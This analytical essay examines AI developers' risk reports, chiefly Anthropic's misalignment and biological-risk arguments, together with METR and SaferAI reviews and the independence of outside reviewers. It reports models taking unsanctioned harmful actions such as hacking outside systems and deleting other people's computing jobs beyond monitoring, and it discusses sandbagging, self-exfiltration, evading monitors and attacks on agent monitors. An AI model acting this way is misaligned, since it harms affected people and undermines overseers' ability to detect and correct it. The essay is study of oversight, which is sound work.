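Anthropic has already seen models misbehave, so for known misalignment it has to argue that the harm is small. In Claim 2, it argues that models misbehave to complete the task they were given, not to pursue some larger aim. Mowshowitz accepts this for catastrophic harm, but worries that Anthropic finds it more reassuring than it should.

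That worry seems justified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that summer's hacking incidents partly to the company's models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The harm a model with this disposition causes depends on the tasks people give it and the systems it can reach, and both are likely to expand as models improve.

Claim 4, on unknown context-dependent misalignment, is weaker than Claim 3, and Anthropic says it has less confidence in this claim. Anthropic argues in part that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true but finds little support for it beyond Anthropic's experience so far. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than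 the pervasive kind, because a model could be misaligned whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it.

### Would safeguards prevent the harm?

Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For most reversible harms from models working inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably try many times, and that many of the attempts would probably happen where monitors could see them. Anthropic expects that it would probably notice at least one attempt and would then probably prevent the catastrophe.

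A conclusion that depends on several likely steps can itself be unlikely. If "likely" means an 80% chance, given that the earlier steps hold, the chance that all four steps hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each step needs a probability of about 95%. Anthropic's argument may meet that standard, but a reader can't tell from the word "likely".

Repeated attempts make detection much more likely if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. If monitors catch one attempt in ten, the chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if the monitors systematically overlook a certain type of action, 20 attempts of that type are no easier to catch than one.

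The argument also doesn't work for irreversible harms, where a single success may be enough. Anthropic deals with these separately, arguing that it would probably detect and limit a model that copied itself to outside computers or ran secretly inside the company. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

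Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic counting on safeguards it hasn't built. Anthropic says that mitigating hidden weaknesses planted in code "should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. Mowshowitz asks when this would be required, what it would involve, and what Anthropic commits to doing at that point. Until Anthropic answers, its statement is better evidence of what it intends than of how much risk remains today.

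For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz disagrees even with this, since misalignment that has gone undetected has already got past the people looking for it. This disagreement affects the risk estimate less than an error in the probability of misalignment could. If safeguards prevented 60% of the harm, 40% would remain, so removing them entirely would multiply this part of the risk by 2.5, whereas if severe pervasive misalignment were 100 times as probable as Anthropic thinks, the risk would be 100 times as high. This part of the argument therefore depends mainly on Claim 3, which depends heavily on Claim 1.

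### Adding up "low" and "very low"

Based on these claims, Anthropic rates the risk of accidental misalignment through the eight pathways as "very low". But the total risk also includes unlisted pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment, both of which it rates as "low".

A total can't be smaller than its largest part. If "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the total would be:

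0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0021

On these figures, the risk that most of the chapter discusses makes up less than 5% of the total, so Anthropic could eliminate it and hardly change the result. Mowshowitz notices the same problem, pointing out that the rating for engineered misalignment already makes the overall risk at least "low". He is inclined to call it "medium", though he still thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is unlikely. He also observes that nobody has strictly defined these words, so it's hard to say who is right.

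### Why the rating rose

Anthropic saw misalignment risk increasing before it raised its rating in August. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Mythos Preview in April, kept the February rating of "very low" but described the risk as "higher than for previous models".

Incidents in cybersecurity tests prompted the August increase, but Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and said it was responding to greater uncertainty. According to The Next Web, the review by Mythos 5 describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

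An increase for uncertainty makes sense even if every claim still looks sound. Imagine an argument that puts the risk at one in 100,000, with a 5% chance that the argument is badly wrong and the true risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The total risk is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A more detailed argument wouldn't reduce the total much unless it also made a serious mistake less likely.

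The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to doubt its argument. When it rated the harm from known misalignment in its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which contained one of the most important examples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, records that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

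The company's search for other incidents is also evidence about whether it would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first scan found three incidents of hacking but missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January, in which a model had broken into someone else's system about seven months before the company knew.

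Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts and selecting 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is decent evidence that such incidents are rare in the records Anthropic searched, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would notice the next one in time to limit the damage, as Claim 5 requires.

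### METR's review of the argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

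According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's argument from its staff survey. Such agreement supports Anthropic's rating more than it supports the eight claims.

A review based on a developer's own report can establish whether the conclusion follows from the evidence described there. The reviewers could judge, for instance, whether four moderately strong lines of evidence justify "very unlikely". They couldn't independently check whether the models were bad at hiding their reasoning, or whether the monitors covered as much activity as Anthropic thought. METR also had extensive private data for its November review of the chapter on automated research.

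### Eleven months without biological filters

The August report also describes a safeguard that did not work as Anthropic had assumed. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data.

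According to the report's figures, as given by The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no record of dangerous requests to alert it to the problem. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

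Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. The results were:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts by contractors to test the models' safety | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

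This is reassuring, but the sample of 30 is small. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 transcripts could have been, at 95% confidence. Staff could have read all 378 in a reasonable time. The conclusion also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

A separate failure affected the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw that let them use models outside their assigned work for several weeks, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two of those weeks. Anthropic's own monitoring did not detect this, and the company discovered it in April 2026 after an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

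### What the gap did to the risk estimate

Anthropic admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It retroactively raised its February rating of the risk posed by known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary, notes that misalignment was the only other threat model whose rating went up.

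Staff found no clear misuse in the transcripts they reviewed, so that review alone would not justify such a large revision. Anthropic explains that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound because the gap had lasted eleven months at a company that puts considerable effort into these filters. The gap was therefore evidence about how reliably Anthropic finds such mistakes, as well as about one setting.

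It also shows why a developer has to establish where a safeguard runs as well as how well it performs there. Take a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests. If it covers everything, 1% get through. If 5% of dangerous requests arrive through a channel it doesn't cover, the share that gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

This is about six times as much. Improving the filter to stop 99.9% would reduce the share only to about 5.1%, whereas extending it to the missing channel would bring it back to 1%. A developer that measured only the filter's accuracy would probably choose the less effective improvement.

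In the hospital safety case, "every request passes through the filters" was an assumption. After this incident, developers should support such a statement with evidence. They could regularly send harmless test requests through every route to a model and check that the filter blocks them and the log records them. Anthropic's misalignment argument needs similar evidence for its monitoring, since the agent that deleted other people's computing jobs did so outside that monitoring.

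## How outside reviewers assess risk models

Some outside reviewers grade the text that developers publish, so they can compare many companies by the same criteria. Others examine one developer's argument and see evidence that the public does not. In 2025, for example, someone with access to Anthropic's systems could have discovered the gap in its biological filters, but a careful reader of its publications could not have.

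### SaferAI's grades for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, which also developed the six-step method for estimating cyber risk, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One criterion is whether the company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each domain.

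A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the passage it disputes.

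Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. The scores measure how closely each document meets that benchmark, not how much of the risk the company has dealt with.

Meta scored 41% on the criteria for risk modelling, xAI 31%, and the other ten companies between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, such as Meta's automated attack on a corporate network and xAI's list of bottlenecks for biological weapons. No company gave its scenarios a probability or severity score, so even the best frameworks had threat models but not risk models. None scored above 10% for using red-teaming results to update its risk models, and all twelve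 scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance.

Someone who wants to know about risk modelling should not rely on the overall ranking, because half of each overall score comes from safeguards and governance. Averaging only the two dimensions closest to risk modelling changes the order:

| Company | Overall score | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Average of these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
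| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 23.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 21.5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 21.5% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 17.5% |

Meta overtakes Anthropic, and G42 falls from third place to sixth. G42 owed its high overall rank largely to governance, where it scored 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. xAI, by contrast, did fairly well at describing dangers but scored only 5% for the safeguards it promised against them.

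### What companies could gain by copying one another

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. If one company scored 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 10% and 90%, both would average 50%, but a company that adopted the stronger commitment on each criterion would score 90%.

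A framework that matched the highest of the twelve scores on every criterion would get 54% across all 65 criteria, three times the median. This weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. The 54% is probably a little too high, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest score tends to select cases where the graders were too generous.

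The ceiling is also much higher for governance (75%), where companies can borrow from other industries, than for risk analysis and evaluation (39%). Copying would therefore do much less for risk tolerances and thresholds than for governance, and someone still has to work out how to set those tolerances and thresholds for AI.

### Why rankings disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rated Google DeepMind above Meta.

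Stelling and colleagues explain that the scorecards measure different things. The AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than frameworks. Like AI Lab Watch, it includes safety research and model cards, among other things, which favours Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave credit only for what a framework commits the company to do, and Meta had made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and post-release monitoring than Google DeepMind, which relied more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

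The breadth of the criteria also affects the assessment. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. An expert using it can mark down a framework that includes all the expected elements but combines them badly, which a checklist would miss. But broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them, so two experts may give different grades for reasons that are hard to trace. With SaferAI's 65 narrower criteria, disagreements are easier to locate and companies can see more precisely what to change.

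Which of these rankings to use depends on the reader's question. An investor trying to learn which company takes safety most seriously should give weight to each company's research and conduct. A regulator should look at explicit commitments if it wants to know what it can hold a company to, especially in places like California, where breaking them is illegal.

SaferAI also scored documents that companies have since rewritten. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 might score higher on risk modelling because it requires risk reports that specify threat models, but it might score lower on other criteria because it removed the unilateral commitment to pause.

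SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered everything that companies had published. This study covered only their frameworks, partly because companies differ so much in how many other documents they release. That made the comparison fairer in 2025, but a repeat with the same scope would miss most of Anthropic's risk model, because Anthropic has put most of its reasoning about risk into separate risk reports since February 2026.

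### When a good text hides bad practice

The most serious objection to grading companies on their written frameworks is that the grades measure what companies promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that this method will underrate companies that do more than they document and overrate those that do less. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

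The criteria also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. A developer could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. It could also score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

SaferAI responds that companies ought to publish these practices, so a weak document is a fault in its own right. That is persuasive for accountability, since nobody can hold a company to a practice it has never described. But it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous, which a reviewer can only judge by examining the evidence.

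### METR's three questions

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot in 2025. In that pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asks three questions about each major claim:

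- **Adequacy of information:** does the developer explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily resolve some ambiguity by sharing more?
- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer judge the strength of its evidence correctly?
- **Agreement:** does strong evidence support the claim, whether it comes from the report or from elsewhere?

METR can reject a developer's argument and still accept its conclusion, because the third question allows outside evidence. In May, METR (2026) did much the same with Anthropic's argument about automated research. A reader who sees only the headline "METR agrees" may therefore credit the developer with evidence that METR had to supply.

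METR grades each problem by how much it affects the key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim, but METR doesn't believe it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. These grades are more useful than a count of errors because one false assumption can matter more than many careless sentences.

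In the pilot, METR assessed 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found no critical issues, but it did find significant issues in the reasoning for three claims and in the information for three.

If Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, as was claimed, Anthropic could expect to find signs of any bad intentions in what the model wrote. METR objected that the model might not need to write them down, and could in theory act on "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection reduced its confidence only slightly.

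METR and Anthropic had a smaller disagreement about sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be weaker than it is. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little from this, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to cause harm. METR could see reasons for a model to do it anyway, such as misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

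METR also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Without this, an outsider who finds a mistake in one test cannot tell whether it changes the conclusion.

### Reviewing a draft or the finished report

METR commented on drafts of the pilot report, and Anthropic revised the report in response. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the earlier ones.

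As a result, the public got a better risk report but less information about the company that wrote it. Readers who see the final report and a review that finds only three significant issues can't tell how good the company's argument was before a reviewer improved it. This matters for every risk report that nobody outside the company reviews, because no outside reviewer has improved its argument.

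METR dealt with this differently in March 2026, when it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more critical than the pilot review. METR objected to the reasoning in several places and mentioned some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

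### From documents to desks inside Anthropic

A reviewer's access limits which problems it can find. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

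METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, asking it to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. This is sensible, because a reviewer cannot investigate everything and a false written assurance would embarrass the company. But it works only if the company knows the answer. Anthropic did not know at the time that its biological filters were off on the feedback platforms, so it could have given a false assurance in good faith. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

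In 2026 METR had much more access. When it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, this included the performance of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica stresses that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

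On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have desks in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

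A reviewer embedded in a company can notice things that nobody would have thought to put on a checklist. They might overhear engineers discussing a system that the risk report omits, or ask to see the setting that controls a filter. Six embedded reviewers may not find the next gap of this kind, but they have a better chance than a reviewer who only receives documents.

### Who can stop a review from appearing?

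Giving reviewers access helps the public less if the company can suppress their findings. The terms on disclosing findings have varied, even within 2026. For example, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment chapter.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has given up its veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to company terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

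A veto over publication matters even if the developer never uses it. If a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the three unfavourable ones, the public sees seven favourable reviews. A developer whose ten reviews were all favourable would look much the same, so readers have to discount the favourable reviews of both. A developer with nothing to hide makes its favourable reviews more believable by giving up its veto.

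### METR's assessment of four companies

A reviewer who starts from a developer's risk report mostly tests the claims the developer chose to make. METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February and March 2026, started instead from a threat METR chose. That threat was a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

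Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions could the agents take?
- **Motive:** would they try?
- **Opportunity:** could they succeed, given the company's safeguards?

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

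The method has two advantages over reviewing one model at a time. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a review tied to the release would come too late for that period. Covering four companies also lets reviewers see whether a weakness is common to the industry.

METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies chose which of their non-public information METR could use, but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

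METR discloses what it conceded in return. Any company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR pushed back on redactions only when it thought they were important enough. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

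These concessions probably helped persuade four competitors to take part. They also mean that a customer or regulator can't tell from the public report which company has the weakest controls, which is one of the things outsiders most need to know. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Biological risks and SecureBio

METR specialises in autonomous AI, so other reviewers have to cover biology. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which developed the virology test that OpenAI used on its o3 model. In October 2026, Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

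*Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post on the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, argues that a major release should at least get a review in which an outside assessor sees all the private data behind the developer's decision, asks the company follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion about the risk. It cites SecureBio's work on an earlier Anthropic risk report as an example. The post found that Anthropic had disclosed no such review for Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic's risk assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident in it.

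If a benchmark score clearly rules out a dangerous ability, an outside reviewer can check the score. But when the conclusion depends on how several experts interpret mixed results, the reviewer needs to be another expert who can see the same results and say whether they would interpret them the same way.

### What if the developer refuses?

All these reviews took place because a company agreed to them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Such a refusal could mean missing evidence that would change a risk rating, since the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July produced the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk.

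Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the same objection to embedded reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings.

It would be hard for Anthropic to openly revoke METR's access, because it announced the arrangement publicly and people would ask why it had ended. It would be easier for a company to reduce access by no longer inviting reviewers to certain meetings or by taking longer to answer their questions. METR could reveal this, but it would then risk losing its remaining access.

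Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a developer that chooses its own reviewer can avoid the most demanding ones.

Mandatory government testing would remove the need for developers' consent. The EU already has part of this power, since the Commission can demand access to a model, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Voluntary reviews are useful in the meantime because regulators can learn from them what access a reviewer needs and which questions produce informative answers, and a legal right to test a model would achieve little without that knowledge.

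### How independent are the reviewers?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets part of this standard. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it has no obvious need for a developer's money.

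Operational independence is harder to establish, because even a financially secure reviewer can hesitate to offend a company whose models it has to study. AI companies give METR access to models and free usage, and METR needs both for its research. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls in the four-company pilot.

METR staff also have personal ties to the people they review. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

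Reviewers also face a conflict of interest when they assess policies they helped to write. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions its continuing support for companies developing safety frameworks, and SaferAI helped G42 before grading it. Such advice probably improves the frameworks, but a reviewer who recommended a threshold may be slow to notice that it was a bad one. METR has contributed to AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency.

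In five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed every time that the risk was low or very low. This could reflect leniency, but a strict reviewer could also have agreed every time if the risk really was low. Suppose a lenient reviewer would always agree, and a strict one would agree 90% of the time because the conclusions were usually right. The strict reviewer would have a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of agreeing five times in a row. The lenient reviewer would be only about 1.7 times as likely to produce this record, so the record would be weak evidence of leniency.

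In May, METR published criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey, and in November it concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold for automated research months earlier. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have done either.

Even when a reviewer is independent, the public has to trust evidence it cannot see. In November 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about redactions in METR's report on the company's research. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". One remedy would be for a second reviewer to examine the same private evidence without knowing the first reviewer's conclusions.

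Companies have a legitimate reason to limit how many people see their confidential information, because each reviewer who has it is another target for thieves. METR, an outside reviewer, had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

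### Too few experts and no agreed standard

Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff to oversee a company such as Anthropic. Six people cannot follow everything a frontier developer does, and people who know enough to judge a risk model can often work for a developer instead. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argues that access has to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

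Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a deeper problem that more staff would not solve. Reviewers need a standard to audit against, and the science of how AI might escape human control is too young to provide one. Companies seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute cleanly.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Journalists and companies that describe its reviews as audits therefore give them more authority than METR does.

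Reviewers can still answer narrower questions with some confidence. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also succeeded. These exercises don't require an agreed theory of AI risk, because an attack either gets past the monitor or fails. They also test the assumption, important in many safety cases, that somebody would notice if a model misbehaved.

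SaferAI tested its expert reviewer with falsified probabilities, and developers could test outside reviewers in a similar way. With the consent of the reviewer's management, a developer could plant a few errors in the private version of a risk report and count how many the reviewing team found before it learned of the test. If the team missed most of them, the developer, and later the public, would have good reason to put less weight on its agreement with the report.

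## What publishing a risk model can and cannot show

METR's staff at Anthropic can ask to see the data behind a claim. Customers, journalists, academics and most lawmakers have only the documents that developers publish. They can check a developer's reasoning fairly well from these documents, but they can't confirm that the developer followed the process it describes or left out nothing important.

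### What outsiders can check

Readers can often find gaps in a published argument without private data. METR raised two objections to Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that a careful reader of the public version could also have raised. Anthropic had listed the assumptions that must hold for the report's conclusion to cover later models as well, and METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more opportunity to sabotage that developer's research. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before Anthropic concluded that it had dangerous goals.

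Publication also lets people compare companies. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle problems such as monitoring. Sharing these details privately is legally and socially difficult for competitors, so they learn about each other's work mainly from published documents. Cotra thinks more detailed documents would be more useful to these researchers.

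Readers who compare successive documents can see when a company has changed its commitments or become less sure of its conclusions. Anthropic lists changes to two of its thresholds near the start of its August 2026 risk report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than in February, because its models had saturated its best tests.

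A published claim can also embarrass a company later. Anthropic had published its February rating for known biological weapons, so readers could see in August that it had revised the rating upwards. In California, a company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk may be breaking the law.

### What a document cannot establish

A document can show at most what a company believes about its own process, and even an honest description of its safeguards can be wrong. When Anthropic published its February report, its biological filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for about nine months without the company's knowledge.

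Readers also can't tell whether a developer selected its evidence fairly. A dangerous model might have a 30% chance of looking safe on any one test, independently of the others. If the developer names three tests in advance, the model will look safe on all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the developer runs ten tests and publishes the three most reassuring results, the model will look safe on all three about 62% of the time. The published tables would look the same in both cases.

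There is no evidence that Anthropic selects its results like this, but METR learned relevant facts from the company in private. An automated scan for bad incentives in Opus 4.6's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, although a basic human review suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. Experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

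METR published both facts in its review, so the public learned of them anyway. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information it had shared privately. METR did assess Anthropic's redactions. Readers can see where text was redacted because a notice marks the place, but they can't see where information was simply left out. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the August report, but he presumed that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can check by reading the report.

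### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The automated-research section of the August report shows how much a reader can miss even when the published text is defensible. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI. The figure mattered because doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

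METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

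A company that says it has "not yet" reached a threshold factor of two could have a central estimate of 1.2 or 1.9. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true factor exceeds two is then about 0.4% if the central estimate is 1.2, and about 37% if it is 1.9. A company with a 37% chance of having crossed its threshold should be preparing the corresponding safeguards, but readers can't tell from the public wording whether the company is in that position.

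In its November review, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR had a lot of other private data, but the private estimate alone makes this judgment reasonable, because it was so close to two that the true figure could be above two. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. It calls the threshold an "early warning", which a company can cross well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

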